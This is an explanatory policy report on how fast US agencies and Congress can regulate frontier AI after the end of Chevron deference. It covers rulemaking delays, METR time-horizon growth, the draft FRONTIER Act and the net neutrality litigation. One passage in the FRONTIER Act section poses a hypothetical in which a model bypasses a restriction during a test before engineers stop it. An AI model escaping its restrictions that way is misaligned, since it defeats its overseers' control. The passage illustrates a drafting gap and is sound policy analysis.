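Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against every notice-and-comment rule at the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990. Up to 1975, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. After 1975, it finished 65% within a year and needed about two years to reach 90%. But it also issued over 50% more rules a year than before and still completed about 88% of its proposals. Fewer than 1% of the rules took at least five years. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious ossification was fairly weak.

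They also found that the department explained its decisions much better in the later period. In 1959 the National Park Service dismissed the public's views on a rule in one sentence, without saying what they were. In 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words answering comments on signs and structures in a Washington park. Some of the extra time therefore went into more useful explanations.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study of Interior Department rules had started measuring too late in the process. Agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal, because a court may reject a final rule that differs too much from it. A study of ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution by Wendy Wagner and colleagues found an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce also objected that most of Interior's rules were routine. He argued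 that ossification affects the hundred or so economically significant rules that the government issues each year.

Pierce is right on both points, and Interior's records support him. After 1974, the department's wildlife service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with almost all its other rules. Endangered species rules are more controversial and need more scientific evidence. But Pierce goes too far when he applies the EPA's ratio to Interior and suggests that most of its rules really took six to eight years. There is no reason to think a rule about park signs needs as much preparation as one about toxic gases. He also admitted that nobody had systematically studied a large number of economically significant rules.

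Procedural requirements have probably slowed controversial rules a good deal and routine ones much less. A rule on frontier models would be controversial and would depend on disputed science, so it would probably take three or four years from the start of work, and two years would be quick.

### Faster instruments

Agencies have tools other than notice-and-comment rules. The table gives examples from agencies that dealt with drones, automated vehicles and AI. The times are measured from different starting points, so only the large differences mean much.

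| Instrument | Example | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to report | Crashes of automated vehicles | Order June 2021, first reports that summer | Weeks |
| Rule without a prior proposal | Register of small drones | Plan October 2015, rule December 2015 | Two months |
| Guidance | Planned changes to AI medical devices | Statute December 2022, draft April 2023, final text December 2024 | Three months to a draft, almost two years to the final text |
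| Enforcement | False claims by investment advisers about their use of AI | Claims from 2019, penalties March 2024 | Up to five years |
| Notice-and-comment rule | Small drones within the operator's sight | Statute February 2012, proposal February 2015, rule June 2016 | Over four years |
| Notice-and-comment rule | Drones beyond the operator's sight | Statute February 2012, proposal August 2025 | Over thirteen years to a proposal |
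| Notice-and-comment rule | Predictive analytics in investment | Proposal July 2023, withdrawal June 2025 | Never took effect |

In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fit drones safely into American airspace by September 2015. The FAA missed that deadline, but the statute let it exempt some operators in the meantime, and from 2014 it exempted film companies and then thousands of others. Its 2016 rule allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, in daylight and within sight of the operator. Operators needed individual permission to fly farther. In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule for longer flights, and the agency took almost fifteen.

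The FAA set up its drone register in two months by skipping the proposal stage. Less than eighteen months later, the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down for hobbyists. The court held in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) that a 2012 law plainly barred new rules on model aircraft. Chevron was still in force, but it required courts to defer to an agency's reading only when a statute was ambiguous. Congress restored the register seven months after the ruling.

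The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the crash-reporting order under its power to demand information when it investigates possible defects. It told more than a hundred companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, in most cases within a day of learning about them. A year later it published data on several hundred crashes. In 2024 NHTSA enforced the order against the robotaxi company Cruise, which agreed to pay $1.5 million for incomplete reports on a crash that had badly injured a pedestrian. But the order did not require companies to make their cars safer. To adapt its crash-protection standards to vehicles without steering wheels, NHTSA had to issue a rule, which took two years from proposal to publication.

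The SEC was the fastest of the four agencies in GAO's study, but it never adopted its proposed rule on predictive analytics. The rule would have made brokers and investment advisers remove conflicts of interest from software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, for example by nudging them to trade more often. The industry objected that the rule covered far too much ordinary software, and the SEC withdrew it under a new chairman. While the proposal was pending, the SEC used its existing powers to fine two advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

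The figures from GAO and Cato show that agencies differ in speed, but each of these three agencies also moved much faster with one instrument than with another. Agencies mostly use the fast instruments to gather information, give advice or punish conduct that was already illegal. An agency that wants developers to do something new before they release a model will usually need a rule.

The APA lets an agency issue a binding rule without first proposing it if the agency has "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them as final or interim rules without a prior proposal, citing good cause for most. Fifty-five of the 128 responded to COVID-19, and outside the pandemic years agencies issued only two to ten such rules a year. Some statutes also let agencies skip the proposal, and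 the Commerce Department issued its short-lived AI diffusion rule on exports as an interim rule.

Agencies also seem to take such shortcuts when they do not expect a lawsuit. In *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, Raso (2015) found that agencies avoided the usual procedures for more than 90% of rules when the threat of a suit was low, and less often when it was higher. AI developers can afford to sue, so an agency regulating them could not count on avoiding a lawsuit.

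### Two years of rulemaking and six doublings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by "time horizon". It gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and usually does better on shorter ones.

When the SEC proposed its analytics rule in July 2023, the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In February 2025, four months before the SEC withdrew the proposal, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. These figures, from METR's data, represent a roughly seventeenfold increase while the proposal was pending. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

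Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time for AI models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in May, using the stricter standard of an 80% success rate, and Anthropic wrote in June that the horizon was doubling "roughly every four months". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January, gave 89 days for the period since 2024, but a correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%.

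At four months per doubling, a two-year rulemaking spans six doublings:

24 months ÷ 4 months = 6, and 2⁶ = 64.

If the best model had a one-hour horizon when an agency began a two-year rulemaking, and horizons doubled every four months, the best model at the end would have a 64-hour horizon, or eight working days. At the older pace of about seven months per doubling, which METR measured over 2019 to 2025, the horizon would grow about elevenfold. A four-year rulemaking would span twelve doublings at the faster pace, a factor of 4,096, which is too far to extrapolate confidently.

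Even the shorter calculation is only a rough guide. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can yet confirm that the trend has continued beyond that point. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, far below what most employers would accept, and a longer horizon on software tasks does not translate directly into a greater risk of catastrophe.

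A rule also need not go out of date as quickly as AI advances. A duty to report serious incidents within a day would make as much sense after six doublings as before, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities to test for might by then miss the ones that mattered. The medical device guidance in the table offers one way around this problem. A manufacturer can get the FDA's advance approval for a plan to update its AI model, then make the planned changes without a new application, though Congress had to pass a law to allow this.

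### What deference does to speed

Almost all the post-1984 rulemakings in these studies took place under Chevron, including the 16 in GAO's study and the small-drone rule. Deference did not make agencies fast. Pierce blames the courts for much of the delay, but chiefly because they apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test so strictly. Bringing back Chevron would not relax that test.

The loss of Chevron could still slow rulemaking. An agency now has to show, before it publishes a rule, that its reading of the statute is the best one, which may take more legal work. Potter, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, studied more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and found that agencies moved significantly more slowly when the President, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with them. The complexity of the rules did not explain the difference. If judges have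 become more willing to reject agencies' readings, some agencies will probably slow down or wait for a better moment.

*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) found that agencies finished economically significant rules sooner when they closely involved more kinds of staff, but that faster rules appeared more likely to lose in court. An agency could therefore reasonably respond to *Loper Bright* by taking longer to write rules.

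After an agency publishes a rule, further delay comes from lawsuits. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the rule, but a judge can suspend it, and an agency that loses may have to start again. If the end of Chevron makes a challenged rule 20 percentage points more likely to be struck down (the upper estimate from Barnett and Walker's figures) and a replacement takes two years, the expected extra delay is 0.2 × 24 months, or about five months. That is slightly longer than METR's time horizon takes to double, and much less than the time the agency spent writing the rule. Five months is an average, however. Most rules would not be delayed at all, while a few would be delayed by two years, or permanently if the statute does not allow a replacement.

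One study, mentioned in a review in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, makes such losses look less serious. William Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies, and concluded that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals." But Jordan published in 2000, when courts were reviewing rules under Chevron. An agency that loses because it explained a rule poorly can write a better explanation, but it may have no way to repair the rule if the court rejects its reading of the statute.

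Little evidence has emerged since June 2024. Mulvey and Porter Wright both describe agencies as more careful about their legal justifications, but neither reports how much time this adds. It is also too soon to tell from completed rules, because at the average pace Public Citizen found, an economically significant rule that entered the government's agenda the day after *Loper Bright* would be finished around the end of 2026.

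Counts of rules do not help much either. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* reports that agencies issued significant final rules more slowly in 2025 than in President Biden's first year. The new administration wanted less regulation, so the slowdown would probably have happened under Chevron too.

### Staff, White House review and elections

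The White House reviews most significant rules before agencies publish them, though it did not review the SEC rules in GAO's study. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, a review typically takes about two and a half months. That is a small part of a process lasting several years, although agencies also spend time on the cost-benefit analysis that reviewers expect. An early study of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, also mentioned in Jotwell, found almost no connection between White House review and how long a rulemaking took. Reviewers do change rules, including 10 of the 12 they reviewed in GAO's sample.

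Staffing cuts could matter more. Caputo notes that in February 2025 the President ordered agencies to prepare for large staff cuts. Carrigan and Mills's finding suggests that losing economists, engineers or lawyers could slow rules that need all three. The size of the delay is hard to estimate because the agencies GAO examined in 2009 did not know how many hours their staff spent on individual rules. AI tools might make up for some of the loss by sorting comments and searching records, but they would not replace the engineers an agency needs to question a developer about its model.

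A change of President can stop a rule. GAO found that since 1981, every new administration that replaced one from the other party had asked agencies to delay recently issued rules so it could reconsider them. The SEC abandoned its analytics rule five months after the change in 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the reporting rule for frontier developers that it had proposed in September 2024. To finish a rule before the next presidential term begins, an agency has to start within the first eighteen months of the current term if the rule takes two and a half years, and on the first day if it takes four.

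## Whether Congress can legislate on AI in time

Supporters of *Loper Bright* want elected legislators to make AI policy, so their case depends on Congress passing laws in time to be useful. Agencies take three or four years to issue a contested rule, so Congress would not have to move quickly to match them. It has occasionally moved much faster, but only on narrow questions.

### Technical advice for legislators

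Congress used to have its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in the mid-1970s and reported to a board of senators and representatives split equally between the parties. By the end it had about 140 staff and $22 million a year. A new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. The same majority cut House committee staff from about 2,100 to under 1,300, and the number has stayed well below its old level.

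The Congressional Research Service and GAO, Congress's auditor, do part of the OTA's work. GAO's science and technology team, set up in 2019, has grown to more than 100 people, but its studies often take a year or more. The research service can answer a question in days, but its staff of about 600 has to cover every subject Congress deals with, and it does not recommend policies.

In autumn 2026 five House members from both parties introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment under a new name. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the office would have to answer legislators' questions within two weeks. The bill provides no money, and the latest funding request was for $6 million, roughly an eighth of the original office's budget after adjusting for inflation. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses.

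A revived office would help, but a lack of expertise is probably not what holds up AI legislation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. He has spent 2026 trying to get an AI safety law through the House, and has struggled mostly with committees, allies and the legislative calendar.

### Many bills and few laws

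The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, tracked more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. That count slightly understates what Congress has done, because it often puts AI provisions into larger bills. The defence act it passed in December 2025, for example, covers how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) mentions that act but also reports little progress towards a general framework.

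The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024 and the Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote before the session ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it in January. Although the House then approved it by 409 votes to 2, the bill took eleven months to become law.

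Other popular bills have passed one chamber and stalled in the other. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the House was still considering it. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays when data centres need a bigger electricity grid. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

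On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

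The draft might have gone to eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors divided it up. Eleven bills carrying most of its contents cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte told an industry conference, "It is a frustratingly slow process," Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the sponsors introduced on 23 July after seven weeks of redrafting. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI developers, had criticised the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and said Congress was "evolving their approach quickly". Congress can evidently write a technical bill in a few weeks, but this does not show that it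 can pass one as quickly.

### The TikTok law

Congress took 50 days to pass the law that forced the sale of TikTok. Members of the House introduced it on 5 March 2024 and approved it eight days later, by 352 votes to 65. House leaders then attached a revised version to a package of foreign aid that the Senate wanted to pass, and President Biden signed it on 24 April. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell by then, app stores could no longer carry TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

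The question was unusually simple. Legislators already agreed that China was a threat, the measure had one main target, and they could attach it to a bill that had to pass. They had also been arguing about TikTok since 2020, so the 50 days were only the end of a much longer process. The law also constrained the executive less than its text suggests. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and a joint venture took over TikTok's American business only in January 2026.

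Some AI questions are of a similar size. The California Democrat Sam Liccardo told the same September conference that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on them. Legislators could attach such a measure to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the leaders of both parties in the House supported using the bill in November 2026 to restrict exports of AI chips. A licensing system for frontier models would divide legislators much more, and the TikTok law is weak evidence that Congress could pass one quickly.

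### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to an agency

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would regulate frontier developers through the Department of Commerce, mainly through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. All developers of frontier models would have to report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need continuing assessment by a private organisation licensed by the department.

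Congress would settle some of the details itself and expressly delegate others. It would leave a few terms without doing either.

| Question | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| How much harm counts as catastrophic | Congress: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Which models the law covers | Congress, by a computing threshold that the Under Secretary may raise |
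| What a developer's safety plan must contain | Congress lists nine topics, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements |
| When a change to a model is "substantial" enough to need a new report | The Under Secretary, by criteria that fit Congress's definition |
| Who may assess the largest developers | The Under Secretary, through licences |
| What "loss of control" of a model means | Nobody in particular, so the courts |

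The bill answers the question about "release" that Justice Kagan's argument for agencies raised. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to outsiders, except when access is mainly for development or testing. The assessments and emergency powers also cover a company's internal use of a model.

The bill requires a developer to report a "loss of control", but it neither defines the phrase nor requires the Under Secretary to define it. Suppose a model bypasses a restriction during a test and engineers stop it ten minutes later. The department could argue that the developer lost control for those ten minutes, and the developer could reply that it kept control because it could stop the model. A court would have to decide which reading is better, and nothing in the bill requires it to defer to the department's.

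The computing threshold has a different weakness, which is that the Under Secretary could raise it but never lower it. The bill requires the department to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, yet better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A small distilled model could therefore fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The drafters clearly knew about distillation, because an emergency order against one model would also apply to models later trained largely on its output.

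The posted text also contains simple errors. Its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but later sections refer to them by letter. It gives the threshold as 10 × 26 operations, or 260, while the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office has the intended figure, 10²⁶. A judge would correct these errors easily, but they show that fast drafting produces mistakes as well as gaps.

How quickly the bill took effect would depend largely on the department. It would have 180 days to issue its main rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, far less than agencies usually need. Yackee and Yackee found that statutory deadlines help only modestly. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans within about a year, whether or not the rules were ready. But assessments of the very largest developers, probably the bill's strongest safeguard, could not start until the department had licensed someone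 to carry them out.

The emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" without waiting for a rule. The first suspension would be a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by renewable orders of 90 days. A court reviewing a final order would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the department's forecast of the danger but would interpret the statute without deferring to the department. The bill would also bar the government from using any older statute to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would end arguments about how much the Defense Production Act allows in such cases, but it would leave the government with no other statute to use if a court read the new power narrowly.

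At the start of December 2026 the bill was still in committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in part to the Science Committee, the day it was introduced. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but Trahan was instead rewriting the bill, possibly without him. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, who cite Politico, her version would require more incident reports, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the bill will have to be reintroduced.

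### After the 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, according to Associated Press race calls cited in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues put the new majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

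The incoming majority has many plans for AI. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce several AI bills and wants to ban superintelligent AI, and that Representative Yvette Clarke wants rules on how AI companies use personal data. Crowell & Moring list many other proposals, including one that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system that had caused certain catastrophes and another that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent AI safety agency. Even a very active Congress would therefore leave much of the work to agencies.

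The new Democratic majorities are too small to legislate without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies. Before the election Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

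Democrats also disagree about who should write the laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is about to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* predicts that hearings and investigations will take the place of legislation if it stalls. Hearings and investigations can uncover facts and embarrass a company, but they cannot make it test a model.

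A narrow law on incident reporting or audits is possible in 2027, particularly as part of a bill that Congress has to pass. A general law on frontier models is unlikely before 2029 unless President Trump changes his mind, either on his own or because of a serious accident. Sanders has some hope that Trump will do so without an accident because, he says, Trump "changes his mind every day."

### Legislating once and delegating the rest

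Congress does not have to amend a law every time the technology changes. It can pass one good statute that expressly gives an agency the power to adapt it, and the speed of later changes then depends on the agency. Goodwin and Holm's early sample suggests that courts usually uphold what an agency does under such express authority.

Kagan objected that legislators cannot know in advance which words will cause trouble. Congress can avoid much of this problem by letting an agency define a statute's terms as a group. The Securities Exchange Act, for instance, lets the Securities and Exchange Commission define "technical, trade, accounting, and other terms" used in the Act, so long as its definitions are consistent with the Act's provisions and purposes. A similar sentence in the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary define "loss of control" and change the definition later. It would not let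 the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold, because Congress would have reserved that decision for itself.

Congress could instead tell courts to accept the department's reasonable readings of certain provisions. It set the standard of review for a single provision in 2010, when it told courts to give a banking regulator's decisions about displacing state law only as much weight as their reasoning deserved, which is roughly Skidmore respect. A clause requiring deference would restore Chevron for part of one statute, unless the courts adopted Thomas's view that the Constitution forbids it. Restoring Chevron for every statute is even less likely. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats introduced a bill to do so in July 2024, but it did not advance.

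Delegated definitions are the better choice, since they give the agency nearly the same freedom without the constitutional dispute.

### The constitutional limit on delegation

The Constitution limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. But several justices have wanted a stricter test, and they had an opportunity to adopt it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

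The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress required the funding to be "sufficient" for those purposes but set no maximum. The challengers argued that this amounted to an unlimited power to tax. They also objected that a private company calculated how much the programme needed.

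The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the limits of its power, and must give more guidance when the power is greater. The word "sufficient" met this standard because it set a maximum as well as a minimum, so the commission could not raise more than the programme needed. The private company's role was acceptable because the company worked under the commission, which made the final decisions. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito.

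The FRONTIER Act would probably survive this test. It states its aim, defines catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars, and lists what a safety plan must cover. The private assessors resemble the company in the telecommunications case, since the department would license them and only the Secretary could suspend a model. The major questions doctrine would also be a weak objection, because the bill explicitly grants the power to suspend models. A one-line statute telling an agency to "make AI safe" would be much more vulnerable.

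Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that the end of Chevron had eased many of his concerns about broad delegations. An agency can no longer expand a delegation by exploiting its ambiguities, so he saw less need to restrict delegations themselves. If other justices agree, *Loper Bright* has made express delegation safer. By the same reasoning, a clause restoring Chevron for an AI statute could revive his concerns about delegation.

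### Whether Congress has changed its habits

If the accountability argument is right, Congress will legislate more, or more precisely, now that agencies cannot fill every gap in a statute. There is no good evidence of this yet. Scholars have counted court decisions since June 2024, but nobody seems to have compared the wording of statutes from before and after that date. Counting new laws would be a poor substitute, since the number depends heavily on which party controls Congress and the White House.

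AI legislation so far gives little support to the prediction that the end of *Chevron* deference would make Congress write more explicit statutes. The TikTok law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act are both precise, but legislators drafted both under *Chevron*, the second ten days before *Loper Bright*. The FRONTIER Act came two years later and contains several express delegations, but Congress was already writing such clauses in the 1970s. The Act also doesn't assign anyone to define "loss of control", which its drafters probably would have done if they had been worried about judges filling the gaps.

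## Net neutrality as a test case

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access should not block, slow down or favour particular websites and services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has imposed it, repealed it and imposed it again, mainly under definitions that Congress wrote in 1996 and has not revised. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that the rules and their repeal both relied on *Chevron* deference. The latest version reached a court after *Loper Bright* ended that deference, so the dispute allows a comparison of how courts handle the same technology question with and without it.

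### Two categories from 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes two kinds of service. A "telecommunications service" transmits information that the user chooses "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers "a capability" for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise using information "via telecommunications". An ordinary telephone line is a telecommunications service, and everyone agrees that Netflix provides an information service. People disagree about which definition fits the broadband service that carries data between Netflix and its customers.

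The Act treats companies that provide telecommunications services as common carriers, much like railways. These companies must charge reasonable rates, connect with other carriers and pay into a fund for universal service. The FCC can waive many of these duties, and in 2024 it waived most of them. But appeals courts have ruled that it cannot impose net neutrality rules unless broadband companies are common carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025).

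### How opposite readings both survived

In 2002 the FCC decided that cable companies' internet access was purely an information service. The Ninth Circuit appeals court had already concluded in another case that cable internet included a telecommunications service, and it rejected the FCC's view.

The Supreme Court sided with the FCC in *Brand X* on 27 June 2005, by six votes to three. A cable company that uses a data connection to deliver internet access could be said to offer customers both the connection and the access, or only the finished product. Justice Thomas, who later called such deference unconstitutional, wrote for the majority that the word "offering" was ambiguous and that the FCC could reasonably choose the second reading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005) explains that the Ninth Circuit's earlier decision did not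 prevent this, because it had identified only the best reading of the statute and not the only permissible one. Justice Scalia dissented because he thought cable companies plainly offered a telecommunications service as well, and The New York Times quoted him calling the FCC's view "an implausible reading of the statute".

The FCC then changed its mind three times.

| FCC decision | Category for broadband | Court | Result |
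|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on cable internet, 2002 | Information service | Supreme Court, *Brand X*, 2005 | Upheld under Chevron |
| Net neutrality order, 2015 | Telecommunications service | Appeals court in Washington, 2016 | Upheld under Chevron |
| Repeal, late 2017 | Information service | Appeals court in Washington, *Mozilla v. FCC*, 2019 | Upheld under Chevron |
| Net neutrality order, April 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit, January 2025 | Set aside without deference |

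The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal. Under Chevron, the judges asked only whether the agency's reading of the statute was permissible, so they could accept opposite readings. Policy changed after new presidents were elected, because Democrats generally supported the rules and Republicans opposed them.

### The Sixth Circuit's reading

Broadband trade associations challenged the 2024 order in several courts, and a judicial panel sent the cases to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. On 2 January 2025, three of that court's judges unanimously set the order aside in *In re MCP No. 185*. Judge Richard Griffin wrote that applying *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations."

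Griffin followed *Loper Bright* and gave the FCC no deference. He accepted that the internet is complicated and that the FCC has significant expertise, but held that this expertise could not "overwrite the plain meaning of the statute."

Griffin based his reading on the phrase "offering of a capability". The FCC had argued that companies such as Netflix and Google provide the information service, while broadband companies only carry the data. Griffin replied that a company provides an information service if it gives customers the ability to do one of the things on the statute's list, even if it does not store or process information itself. He reasoned that broadband meets this test because it lets customers retrieve films from Netflix's servers. He took the meaning of "capability" from 1990s dictionaries.

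He found more support in another part of the 1996 Act, which refers to an information service "that provides access to the Internet" and declares a policy of keeping the internet free of regulation. The FCC had called internet access an information service from 1998 until 2015. Under *Loper Bright*, that long-held position counted against the FCC's new one.

The FCC objected that a telephone line also lets people retrieve information from others, so Griffin's reading would turn telephone service into an information service. Griffin answered that "information" in the Act means recorded knowledge, such as data on a computer, whereas a telephone call carries what the speakers are saying at that moment. The FCC pointed out that voicemail and call menus are recorded too. Griffin regarded them as extras that do not change the telephone's core function of plain transmission.

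That answer is not very convincing, because the FCC argued that plain transmission had become the core function of broadband as well. Griffin's historical evidence is better but imperfect, because most internet companies in 1998 sold dial-up access over telephone lines they did not own, and the FCC did not extend its view to companies with their own cables until 2002.

Griffin classified broadband with little discussion of engineering and without resolving the main technical dispute about it. The broadband companies had argued that they also process information themselves, by looking up the numerical addresses of websites and keeping copies of popular content close to customers. Griffin did not rule on this argument because the ability to retrieve data was enough to settle the classification.

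### Why earlier rulings did not bind the court

The broadband companies also argued that *Brand X* had already decided the case in their favour, because *Loper Bright* left the holdings of the Chevron era in force. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, although accepting the argument would have led to the same result. *Loper Bright* protected rulings that "specific agency actions" were lawful, and the 2024 order was a different action from the 2002 FCC ruling that *Brand X* had upheld. The court also did not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decisions, since one federal appeals court does not bind another.

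The Congressional Research Service infers that an order a court upheld under Chevron may be safe, while a new order is open to challenge even if it rests on the same legal theory. This could discourage agencies from updating old rules to cover new kinds of AI systems, because they might have to defend again an interpretation that a court accepted years ago.

Other courts could disagree. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) argues that courts should need an extraordinary justification to overrule or avoid a decision that upheld a regulation under Chevron, partly because agencies rarely reversed such regulations, with net neutrality being an exception.

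### A delegated definition that did not help

The 2024 order also covered mobile internet access, which has its own categories under a 1993 provision. A mobile company is a common carrier if its service connects with "the public switched network". Congress let the FCC define that phrase by regulation, much as Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model".

The FCC used this power to add internet addresses to a definition based on telephone numbers, reasoning that technology had changed and people could now call ordinary telephones from internet apps. The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument in 2016, but the Sixth Circuit rejected it. Griffin found that in 1993 the phrase meant the telephone network, and that the word "the" referred to a single network. He saw nothing in the statute that let the FCC change the original meaning "to adapt to new technology."

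This is a narrow view of delegation. The FCC could presumably still decide which telephone networks counted, but the power to define a phrase gives an agency much less discretion if it has to stay within what the phrase meant when Congress passed the law. Supporters of agency latitude should worry more about this part of the decision than the part on home broadband, because express delegation is their main remedy for the loss of Chevron.

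However, this is only one court's decision, and in Goodwin and Holm's sample, agencies nearly always won once a court had found that Congress gave them discretion. "Frontier model" is also a looser term than "the public switched network" was in 1993. A careful drafter would still add that the agency may revise its definition as the technology changes.

### After the ruling

The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case. By then the FCC had a new chairman, Brendan Carr, who had welcomed the decision, so the decision whether to seek Supreme Court review fell to four public-interest groups. They obtained extra time and announced on the last day, 8 August 2025, that they would not petition. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) lists the change of control at the FCC and distrust of the Court's majority among their reasons. They also seem to have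 wanted to avoid a precedent that could prevent future FCC rules, according to Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025).

On the same day, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) removed the 2024 rules from the federal code. The rules had never taken effect because the Sixth Circuit suspended them in August 2024. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) kept an older requirement that broadband companies publish accurate information about their network management, performance and terms. The FCC can therefore still require some disclosure from a service it cannot regulate as a common carrier.

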